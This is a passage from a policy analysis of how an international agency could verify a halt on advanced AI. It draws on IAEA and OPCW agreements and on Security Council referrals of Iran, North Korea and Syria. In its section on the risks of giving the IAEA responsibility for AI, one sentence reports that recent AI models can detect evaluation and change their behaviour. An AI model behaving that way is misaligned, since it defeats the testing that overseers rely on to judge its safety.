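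Small countries had good reasons to want more. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that they often have no say in rules that affect them, and she wanted a switch that would let her government turn off AI systems it had bought. Such a switch would stop a product in one country without affecting its development elsewhere. Few poor countries could investigate an incident themselves. High-income countries have about 500 teams to respond to such incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax. Poor countries would depend on an international agency to tell them whether the great powers were complying with a halt.

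In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. A group of countries with large markets could use this condition to put pressure on companies and governments without a UN agency, much as the halt drafts would deny chips to countries that stay out.

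### Governing AI and halting it

Nearly everything governments have said at these meetings concerns AI governance in general. Incident reports, common tests and even independent oversight all assume that development continues, so a government can support them without supporting a halt. The proposals that Xinhua reported from the Security Council meeting did not include a slowdown. Calls to slow down have come mainly from companies. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all made one in September, but they asked for a slower pace, not a ban.

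China responded coolly to those calls, suggesting that a slowdown could be used to hold back Chinese companies, according to *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* in Tom's Hardware. A halt would raise the same suspicion, especially if it began while American models were ahead. Inspecting both countries equally might ease China's fear of cheating, but it would not close the gap between American and Chinese models.

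The American and Chinese governments object to different things. The United States has rejected global control of AI but agreed to talk directly to China, so an agency inside the UN would face an objection that a bilateral one might avoid. China likes international institutions and has just founded one, but it distrusts slowing AI development, and housing the agency in the UN would not change that. Both positions could change if the two governments came to believe that superintelligence threatened their own survival. Even then, the United States would probably prefer to start with a two-country deal, and China would probably want a larger organization with some connection to the UN.

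## The relationship agreements of the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA is the usual model for an agency that is linked to the UN but is not one of its specialized agencies. Its agreement with the UN, which the IAEA reprinted in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), came into force on 14 November 1957 and has 24 articles. Many deal with routine administration. The others settle how much authority the UN has over the agency and what the agency must tell the Security Council, and these would need the most rewriting for a halt agency.

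### What the 1957 agreement provides

In Article I, the UN recognizes the IAEA as the agency responsible, "under the aegis of the United Nations", for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and as an autonomous organization. In return, the IAEA acknowledges the UN's responsibility for peace and security and promises to act in line with UN policies on disarmament.

The IAEA reports to the General Assembly at each regular session, to the Economic and Social Council on matters in that council's field, and to the Security Council "when appropriate". It must notify the Security Council whenever its work raises a question for that body. It must also report any non-compliance, such as the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, to both the Security Council and the Assembly. These provisions were rarely used at first. According to Papadimitropoulos's *Co-operative networks for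 international development*, by 1987 the IAEA had received only one request to report to the Security Council, in 1981, after Israel attacked a research reactor in Iraq. The IAEA later referred Iran, North Korea and Syria to the Security Council.

The UN cannot give the IAEA orders. If the General Assembly or a UN council adopts a resolution about the agency, the agency must "consider" it and, if asked, report what it did in response. The UN can also put an item on the provisional agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors or General Conference, but their members decide what to do about it.

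The Security Council has a stronger claim to the IAEA's information than the rest of the UN does. Article II lets the IAEA withhold information from the UN if it judges that sharing it would betray the confidence of a member state or of anyone else who supplied it. But this right is subject to Article IX, which obliges the IAEA to give the Security Council the information and assistance it requests for keeping the peace. So the IAEA probably could not refuse such a request on grounds of confidentiality.

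Article X commits the UN to letting the IAEA ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions on legal questions arising from its work, except those about its relations with the UN. Only states can be parties to a full case before the court, so the agency cannot sue a member there. To work around this in the agency's contracts with states, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) suggested in *Atoms for Peace* that both sides could promise in advance to accept the court's advisory opinion.

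The remaining ties are administrative. The General Assembly may comment on the IAEA's administrative budget, as it may on a specialized agency's. The UN and the IAEA agree to develop common employment standards, avoid competing for recruits and cooperate on a pension fund. IAEA staff may travel on a UN laissez-passer, which works like a passport in countries that recognize it. Both the General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference must approve any amendment to the agreement. The agreement has no clause on how either side could end it.

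### Why the IAEA is not a specialized agency

The United States originally wanted the IAEA to be a specialized agency. Its proposals, which the United Nations (1956) circulated to a committee advising Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, would have recognized the IAEA as "the specialized agency" in its field, under an agreement much like those of the existing specialized agencies. The Soviet Union had been asking for closer ties to the UN than that. Bechhoefer and Stein recount that in an exchange of notes with Washington that began in late 1954, it demanded that the agency be closely connected to the UN, and to the Security Council in particular.

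At a closed meeting of Hammarskjöld's committee on 29 May 1957, India's delegate recalled that the General Assembly had decided after long debate to avoid the term "specialized agency" for the IAEA, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957). The Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, said that the IAEA had a much closer relationship to the UN than the specialized agencies did, and that the words "under the aegis" were meant to show this. Canada's delegate thought the phrase implied that the UN had overall authority. At least some of the IAEA's founders thought they were tying it more tightly to the UN than a specialized agency, although people now tend to cite it as an example of independence from the UN.

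Papadimitropoulos, who worked at the IAEA, later gave a more practical explanation. The work of specialized agencies falls under the Economic and Social Council, but the IAEA safeguards material that could go into nuclear weapons, so it needed a direct link to the General Assembly and a way to reach the Security Council. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a halt agency. Much of the IAEA's work is promotional, such as helping poorer countries use nuclear technology, so it has something to discuss with the Economic and Social Council, while an agency that only enforced a halt would have very little.

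Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to authorize UN organs and specialized agencies to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions. The IAEA did not qualify, because it had avoided the label of specialized agency and was not a UN organ either. The commission preparing the agency wanted the right anyway. The UN's legal counsel, Constantin Stavropoulos, warned the committee that getting the same result by another method might amount to rewriting the Charter. Emelyanov replied that the IAEA should not have fewer rights than a specialized agency. The final text provides only that the UN "will take the necessary action" and does not specify the action. A halt agency with the same status would face the same problem, although the Assembly could ask the court a question on its behalf.

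### The dispute over "primarily"

The sharpest argument at the May meeting arose when the specialized agencies objected vigorously to the preparatory commission's draft, which called the IAEA "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The International Labour Organisation (ILO) feared that the IAEA would take over the protection of workers from radiation. Ralph Bunche, a UN under-secretary, gave the example of teaching about atomic energy in schools, which he said would mainly concern UNESCO. Another UN official, Martin Hill, pointed out that the standard agreements deliberately avoided defining an agency's responsibilities, because its own treaty already did so and agencies' fields often overlapped.

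Britain and Brazil wanted to keep the word "primarily". France conceded that the IAEA's Statute did not justify the word but still thought it useful, since the General Assembly wanted atomic work in one place. Canada read it as a limit, because primary responsibility is not exclusive responsibility. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that most of the committee favoured the word but reserved his own position.

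He got his way within a month, when a joint meeting of the committee and the preparatory commission on 24 June approved the agreement without the word. It is missing from the United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), which went to the General Assembly in July. As compensation, the two sides put on record that the IAEA would have "the leading position in this field". The IAEA then had to settle the overlaps one at a time. Its *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies* lists separate agreements with eight specialized agencies, including the ILO and UNESCO.

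A halt agency that claimed leadership on AI would provoke a bigger dispute, because the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's scientific panel, WAICO and many national regulators already work on AI. The agency would have an easier time if it claimed only the job of verifying limits on chips and training, which nobody else does.

### The OPCW's looser ties

The OPCW's agreement with the UN follows the same general plan as the IAEA's, but it omits the reference to the UN's aegis and recognizes the OPCW as independent as well as autonomous. The IAEA agreed in 1957 to join the committee of agency heads that later became the Chief Executives Board. The OPCW has no seat on that board.

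Both organizations report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to a United Nations chart of its system. Both also need the Assembly's help to get an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The IAEA must report every case of non-compliance, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's Executive Council to bring a case directly to the two UN bodies only when the council judges it especially grave and urgent.

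That discretion is sensible for minor breaches, such as a late declaration, which the Security Council has no reason to discuss. It is more dangerous in serious cases, because a council that includes the accused country's allies can decide the matter is not urgent.

The Convention is a more useful model than the IAEA agreement for dealing with countries that never joined. If someone reports the use of chemical weapons involving such a country, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General. In August 2013, OPCW experts went to Syria as part of a UN investigation, before the country had joined the Convention. A halt agency would need a similar arrangement, because a government planning to build superintelligence might well stay out of the treaty.

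### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States got the OPCW to dismiss its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The members had unanimously re-elected him two years earlier, for a term ending in 2005. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organization. Bustani said their real objection was to his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have put OPCW inspectors in the country while the United States was making its case for war. An American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. In April a special session of all the members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions.

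The OPCW's autonomy from the UN did not protect him, because the pressure came from a member state that paid about 22 percent of the OPCW's budget and used the organization's own voting rules. Putting the agency inside the UN would not have solved this. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN's own Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

The Administrative Tribunal of the ILO, a UN specialized agency, hears employment disputes for many international organizations. In 2003 it ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year.

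The director of a halt agency would need better protection from dismissal, because the job might require accusing the United States or China of cheating. The obvious first step is to require the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss a director. Bustani would have kept his job under that rule. The 48 votes against him came from slightly less than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained, but abstentions did not count. The treaty could also let a tribunal review a dismissal before it took effect. Both rules would make it harder to remove an incompetent director, but that seems acceptable for an agency whose findings have to be credible.

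Financial pressure is harder to prevent. A cap on each member's dues would limit the damage any one member could do by withholding payment, but it would not help under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because the United States and China would pay for everything. Apparently neither country could dismiss the director alone, but either could refuse to approve the next budget.

### Adapting the clauses for a halt agency

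Much of the IAEA's 1957 agreement with the UN would work for a halt agency with only the names changed. The agency could send the General Assembly an annual report, let the Assembly comment on its administrative budget, and use the UN's travel documents. Inspectors would also need immunities and visas, which depend on separate agreements with states. The table lists the clauses that would need new wording and some that the IAEA agreement lacks.

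| Subject | IAEA agreement | Version for a halt agency |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Responsible for the peaceful uses of atomic energy | Responsible for verifying limits on AI chips and training, in civilian and military projects |
| Violations | Report every case; no deadline | Report illegal training and hidden chip clusters at once; put minor breaches in the annual report |
| Suspected violations | Notify the Security Council if a question for it arises | Director-General notifies the Security Council within 24 hours of credible evidence, without a vote |
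| UN resolutions | Consider them; no deadline | Consider them within seven days; only the agency's members can change the training limits |
| Confidential information | May withhold it, except from the Security Council | May withhold technical details that would help anyone build AI, even from the Security Council |
| Security Council decisions | Give information and assistance on request | Also refuse to authorize chip transfers that the Council has banned |
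| Staff | Avoid competing with the UN for recruits | May pay technical staff more than UN rates |
| Non-members | No specific clause | Report evidence of illegal projects anywhere |
| Termination | No clause | Two years' notice by either side; the agency keeps its duty to report violations |

The new agency's recognition clause has to omit the word "peaceful", because a halt would have to cover military projects. The IAEA agreement could leave weapons programmes aside because the nuclear powers did not intend to give theirs up. The new agency should also be careful about promising to follow UN policies. The IAEA's promise covers disarmament, which the UN has consistently supported. But the UN also wants poorer countries to have more AI, and a government could cite a resolution to that effect against the agency's limits on chips. It would be safer to promise only to respect the purposes and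 principles of the UN Charter.

The biggest change is the need for speed. The people who drafted the IAEA agreement considered requiring "prompt" consideration of UN resolutions. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate objected that the agency's governing bodies might not be in session. The committee agreed to put the idea in a separate sentence, but the final agreement has no such sentence. Nuclear inspectors could usually accept this delay because building a secret enrichment plant takes years, but a few thousand smuggled chips could exceed the draft treaties' training limit within a week. A report that waited for the next scheduled council meeting could easily come after the model was finished.

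The Director-General should be able to notify the Security Council without a vote, because the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues propose would let either superpower block a report about itself. But a mistaken notice could help start a war, since both recent draft treaties allow members to attack a suspected project. The clause should therefore separate a notice, which would state the evidence and the inspectors' confidence in it, from a formal finding that a state has broken the treaty. The council would still make that finding.

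The agreement cannot oblige the Security Council to act on the notice, or even to meet. Brazil's delegate ran into this limit in 1957, when he proposed requiring the Secretary-General to place the IAEA's items on the General Assembly's provisional agenda. Hammarskjöld answered that the Charter did not allow him to accept this obligation, and that he could only bring items to the Assembly's attention. A halt agency could get the same promise with a deadline, so that all fifteen members of the Security Council received its notice the same day.

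Confidentiality is harder, because the agency would hold two kinds of secrets. Its chip register would show where every large cluster is and who runs it, which would help an attacker or a thief. Its inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models, or see the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without doing the training. Under the IAEA's wording, all of this could be requested by the Security Council, whose ten elected seats rotate among the UN members without a permanent seat.

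The Council would need to know where an illegal cluster was, how large it was and how the inspectors found out. It would not need the training method or the weights, so the agency could withhold those without weakening its case or, better still, inspectors could avoid collecting them. But members of the Council who doubted a finding would want to check it, and the agency's word alone is a poor basis for sanctions. As a compromise, a few experts chosen by the Council could examine the evidence at the agency's headquarters without taking copies. The IAEA's protection for "anyone" who supplies information in confidence should stay as it is, since it would cover an engineer who reported an employer.

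The American proposals of 1956 also included a clause worth reviving, which the final agreement omits. It would have required the IAEA to have "due regard" to its members' duty under Article 48 of the Charter to carry out Security Council decisions. Such a clause would matter more for a halt agency than for the IAEA, because a halt agency should not be able to authorize a chip sale that the Council had banned.

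The IAEA's staffing clause is meant to create common conditions of employment across the UN system. A similar clause would make it hard for a halt agency to recruit the engineers it needs, because AI companies pay them far more than the UN does. A halt would presumably lower those salaries, though companies could still hire people for permitted work. The agency could keep the common rules for its administrators and set its own pay for inspectors and chip specialists.

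Finally, the IAEA agreement lacks a clause on deadlock in the Security Council. A permanent member that vetoed any response to a violation could argue that the matter was before the Council and that other countries should leave it there. The new agency's agreement should state that a report to the Council does not prevent the agency from continuing its inspections, or its members from imposing the penalties that their treaty allows. This clause could not settle whether members may use force, which would still depend on the UN Charter.

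## Giving the IAEA responsibility for AI

The IAEA already has inspectors, a board that judges their findings and a way to report violations to the Security Council. Governments that want to act quickly could give it responsibility for enforcing a halt instead of building a new agency. But its Statute, the treaty that created it, covers only atomic energy.

### What the Statute allows

The IAEA's objectives under Article II of its Statute are to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Article III lets it apply safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. It can apply them to whatever it supplies, to any "bilateral or multilateral arrangement" whose parties request them, and to a state's own activities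 "in the field of atomic energy" at that state's request.

Read very literally, the clause about arrangements between states has no such limit, so the United States and China could sign an agreement on AI and ask the IAEA to safeguard it. This reading would be hard to defend, because Article II still confines the agency to atomic energy and Article XII describes inspectors who account for nuclear material. The Board of Governors could also try to use Article XX, which lets it add "such other material" as it chooses to the definition of source material, from which nuclear fuel is made. But everything else on that list is uranium, thorium or something containing them, so adding AI chips would convince only those who already wanted the IAEA to cover AI. An objecting member could try to take the question to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes about the Statute that negotiation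 has not settled.

A separate treaty could set limits on chips and hire the IAEA to check them. Its parties could cover the cost, since Article XIV already provides for the agency to recover what it spends on safeguards for others. But the parties to one treaty cannot enlarge an agency's powers under another, so the IAEA's members would still have to agree. If they all did, they might read the Statute broadly instead of amending it, but amendment would be safer because a broad reading would work only until one of them changed its mind.

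### The amendment of 1999

Any member can propose an amendment. After considering the Board's comments, the General Conference must approve it by two-thirds of the members voting, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. It then takes effect for every member, including those that opposed it, although members can leave.

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force. By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 members had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, now also lists Niger and Senegal, which brings the total to 70. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it, even though the US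 government is the depositary, which collects the acceptances. The number required rises as the agency gains members. At the recent pace of about two acceptances a year, the remaining 50 would take another 25 years.

Even if the target is reached, the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90 percent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. Laura Rockwood of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation told delegates in September 2025 that the amendment was a compromise after long negotiations over how to balance efficiency with fair representation (VCDNP, 2025). An AI amendment would not need a regional list. But on the same day in 1999, the General Conference approved a much more routine amendment, to let the agency budget for two years at a time, and members have not brought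 that into force either.

These comparisons may be unfair, because the size of the Board is not an urgent matter and governments that feared superintelligence would presumably ratify faster. Members have also completed three amendments, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, but all three changed the makeup of the Board rather than the agency's work. An AI amendment would need acceptances from about 120 governments, most of which have few AI chips, before it could authorize inspections in the two countries with the most chips.

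### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided an amendment

Governments once gave the IAEA a major new task without amending its Statute. Article III of the 1968 NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, as the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021) explains. Until then, safeguards had mostly covered specific projects that used nuclear material or equipment from another country, according to Jon Jennekens in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. More than 180 countries now have safeguards agreements.

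The NPT could do this because the IAEA's Statute already let a state request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. The clause had once looked useless. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, asked in *Safeguards*, "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" He then pointed out that the agency now relies on this clause for its NPT inspections. IAEA membership does not oblige a country to accept safeguards, but the NPT obliged its parties to request them, and the Statute allowed the agency to agree.

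The same method would fail for chips. A halt treaty could oblige the United States to request inspections of its data centres, but the IAEA would have no power to accept the request. The agency already had the authority to inspect uranium and plutonium in 1968, so the NPT only had to bring more of them under inspection.

The NPT also does not require safeguards in the countries that would matter most to a halt. Its five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards only through what the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* calls "voluntary offer" agreements. The IAEA has spent decades checking that other countries do not acquire nuclear weapons, whereas inspectors verifying a halt would have to do their most important work inside the United States and China, against the wishes of large companies and perhaps of the armed forces.

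Even with the legal authority settled, the committee that worked out what NPT safeguards should involve needed 82 sessions, according to the IAEA. Some members still dispute how far the resulting agreements go. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood defended the agency's authority to look for undeclared nuclear material as well as check what a state has declared. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) called this a "revisionist" argument that the United States had championed since the 1990–1991 Gulf War. Finding undeclared chips would be a halt inspector's hardest job. A government hiding chips would likewise object that inspectors had no authority to look for them, and it would have a much better case if that authority came from a strained reading of a nuclear treaty.

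### What the agency could contribute

The strongest reason to use the IAEA is that it already exists. It has a Director General, a staff and about 180 members. Its Board can meet whenever it chooses and decides most questions by simple majority. A new agency would need time to set all this up.

The agency also has experience with inspections. Under Article XII, its inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material, and the state's escorts may not delay them. Staff must not disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. Checking a government's register against what is in a building is much the same for chips as for fuel rods, and so is dealing with site managers who try to put off an inspection.

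Article XV of the IAEA's Statute grants the agency and its staff the privileges and immunities they need for its functions. A nuclear inspector who entered a data centre to count chips might have no protection unless AI had become one of those functions. The IAEA's other advantages depend on much the same change. Using the agency would save time only after its members had amended the Statute, and governments that wanted a halt could well bring a new treaty into force before then.

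### The risks of adding AI

The IAEA lacks the experts it would need. Its inspectors can account for plutonium, but few could tell whether a cluster of chips was training a large model or serving customers. This gap is smaller for a halt than for other kinds of AI oversight, because inspectors could count chips and measure their use without judging what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, which makes testing them difficult even for specialists. The IAEA would still need chip engineers and computer security specialists, and it would have to recruit them from the same companies as any new agency.

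The criteria for choosing the Board's members are also wrong for AI. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials", and the General Conference fills the rest by region. Mining uranium can therefore help a country get a seat, but making chips or chipmaking machines does not. No member has a veto, so a majority of other countries could rule against the United States or China, as they could under the draft for an International Superintelligence Agency.

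Nuclear safeguards could suffer even if the AI work went well, because a second inspectorate would compete with the first for money, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. The safeguards system is already under strain from conflict in the Middle East, which the Director General told the Board in June 2026 was damaging it (IAEA, 2026). If the AI work went badly, the harm could be much greater. A government angry about limits on its data centres could retaliate against the nuclear inspectors or leave the agency altogether. The NPT would still oblige most countries to accept nuclear safeguards, but that duty would be difficult to enforce on a country that had just left. The risk that a failed attempt to control AI could weaken control of nuclear technology seems the best reason not to use the IAEA.

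A halt run by the IAEA would also be caught up in the agency's existing disputes. At the 2025 General Conference, members argued over Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, while Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft resolution under American pressure, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Iran also has a long-running dispute with the agency. These disputes are unrelated to AI, but the same diplomats would decide whether an American or Chinese company had broken the rules.

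The IAEA also has a duty to promote atomic energy. Neuneck (2017), a German physicist who works on disarmament, thinks this duty has contradicted the agency's other objective from the start. Members still argue about the balance between the two. In July 2026 Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) complained of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that took most of the regular budget and left help for developing countries dependent on extra contributions. Adding "and artificial intelligence" after "atomic energy" in the Statute would give the agency a duty to accelerate AI. Promotion would have some use in a halt, since poorer countries would want something in return for accepting limits. But the amended Statute would have to confine it to the kinds of AI that the treaty allowed.

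### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People have called for "an IAEA for AI" since 2023, when the idea's supporters included Guterres, the Pope and the leaders of OpenAI. They generally meant a new agency modelled on the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found frequent criticism of the model. Some of the criticism would apply to any international agency, but some would be an especially strong objection to giving the IAEA itself responsibility for AI.

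The most common objection is that software is harder to track than uranium, and the usual reply is to track hardware instead. Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control in one respect, because many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled good with both nuclear and civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for inspecting chips, but it doesn't show that nuclear inspectors should do it. Hatz cites work by Sastry and others, who support controls on hardware but point out that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. They add that a trained model's weights can be released for others to copy, and that nuclear material has no equivalent. Inspectors would need different instruments and, for the weights, different methods.

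Critics also say that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield answers that the leading states agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, though he concedes that scientists are still divided. That agreement may be enough for the agency he proposes, but a halt requires governments to agree that the danger justifies stopping, and they have not done so. The lack of agreement would hold back a new agency too, but a new treaty could start with the countries that were convinced, while amending the IAEA's Statute would need the support of two-thirds of its members.

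Private companies are another difficulty. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models on Stanford University's list for 2022. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and critics doubt that such a body can control companies. But private firms also run nuclear plants, and their governments have to let the inspectors in. A halt treaty would likewise require governments to let inspectors into AI companies, whether the inspectors worked for the IAEA or another agency.

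Some critics call the IAEA a failure. Belfield replies that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. If he is right, governments have good reason to model an AI agency on the IAEA and to avoid burdening the IAEA itself with AI.

### Borrowing from the IAEA

Governments could use some of the IAEA's resources without giving it responsibility for AI, and the easiest to borrow would be its staff. The IAEA could second some experienced inspectors to a halt agency for a year or two to train its staff and help write its procedures. They would work under the new agency's instructions and with its immunities, so the IAEA's Statute would not need amending. They would still be bound to keep the nuclear secrets they had learned. The IAEA could lend only a small number, perhaps a few dozen, because each would be taken away from nuclear work.

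A shared secretariat, in which one staff served both agencies, would save more money but conflict with the IAEA's statute. Article VII puts the Director General under the control of the IAEA's Board and forbids the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, so they could not also answer to a council on AI. The two agencies could cut costs by sharing translators, payroll and perhaps laboratories under a cooperation agreement, which Article XVI permits with organizations whose work is "related" to the IAEA's, but someone other than the IAEA would still have to run the AI inspections.

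The most promising option is a new agency with a statute adapted from the IAEA's. Belfield would also copy the IAEA's dual mandate to promote and control the technology, but a halt agency should leave out promotion or restrict it to permitted AI. The clauses on access and staff independence need little change. The rule on Board seats could favour the countries most advanced in AI, "including the production of chips", which would bring in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea alongside the United States and China. The power to add new materials to the definitions is also worth keeping, because it would let the council cover a new type of chip without waiting for national parliaments to ratify an amendment.

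The clause Fischer described is probably the most valuable one to copy. It would let a new agency inspect data centres in any country that asked, before any ban existed, and a later halt treaty could oblige its parties to ask. Governments could then build the agency while still arguing about the ban. Belfield favours a gradual start of this kind and notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But an agency that began with only voluntary inspections might never move beyond them. The IAEA waited more than a decade for the NPT, which would be far too long for a halt if the computation needed to train AI kept falling.

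## Iran, North Korea and Syria: taking violations to the Security Council

The IAEA and the OPCW have both brought violations to the Security Council, with very uneven results. Iran is the most useful case for a halt agency because the IAEA has referred it twice, with support from Russia and China in 2006 and over their opposition in 2026.

### The first referral of Iran

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board must report any non-compliance it finds, but the Statute sets no deadline for the finding or the report.

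In November 2003 the Director General told the Board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it had processed it. The Board did not call this non-compliance until 24 September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, reportedly including Russia and China. The resolution, reprinted in Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), postponed a decision on the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to send the report, and Russia and China voted in favour.

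In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, the process that produces reactor fuel and, taken further, material for bombs. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions. It added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

The first sanctions came three years after the Director General's report, and Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had a few hundred at the end of 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions probably helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015, but a halt agency could not wait that long.

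### Turning the veto around

Under the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending the UN sanctions and for restoring them through a mechanism that diplomats call "snapback".

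Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated, so Resolution 2231 included a procedure called snapback. Any participant in the nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and within 30 days the Council had to vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). Unless that draft passed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to keep them off.

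The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, which lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

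Russia and China have never accepted this result. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records Russia's representative telling the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal. Both governments now say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions have no legal basis. Iran repeated this in a letter to Guterres dated 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

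Snapback restored the sanctions, but it couldn't make Russia and China apply them, and the two governments have kept the Council from monitoring them. Snapback also revived a sanctions committee and authorized a panel of experts to investigate evasion, but the Council never approved the experts Guterres proposed. By August 2026 the dispute had held up the choice of leaders for the Council's committees for a record eight months (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year, in a vote of 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The British government maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member but concedes that the panel is finished (Foreign, Commonwealth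 and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

### The second referral

The IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board put off its report to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to send one on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

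Few observers expected the Council to act. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan before the bombing, but in November the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location. Iran said inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

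The Board took almost fifteen months to refer its own finding to the Security Council. A halt treaty could shorten this delay by making the report automatic, but it could not restore the agreement among the permanent members that made the first referral effective.

### North Korea and Syria's reactor

In early 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council the same day. In May the Council passed a resolution calling on North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme until the deal broke down in 2002. The Board reported the country again in February 2003, and the Council still imposed no sanctions.

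North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. This is the most worrying precedent for a halt agency, because the Council finally united after North Korea had shown that the weapon worked. The equivalent for AI would be a working superintelligence, and by then sanctions might be useless.

The Council tightened the sanctions several times up to 2017, with Russian and Chinese votes. A panel of experts reported on evasion, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them.

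The Security Council never acted on Syria's nuclear case. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and in June 2011 the IAEA Board concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Council. Russia and China voted against.

| Case | Board finds non-compliance | Board votes to report it | First new UN sanctions |
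|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran, first referral | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
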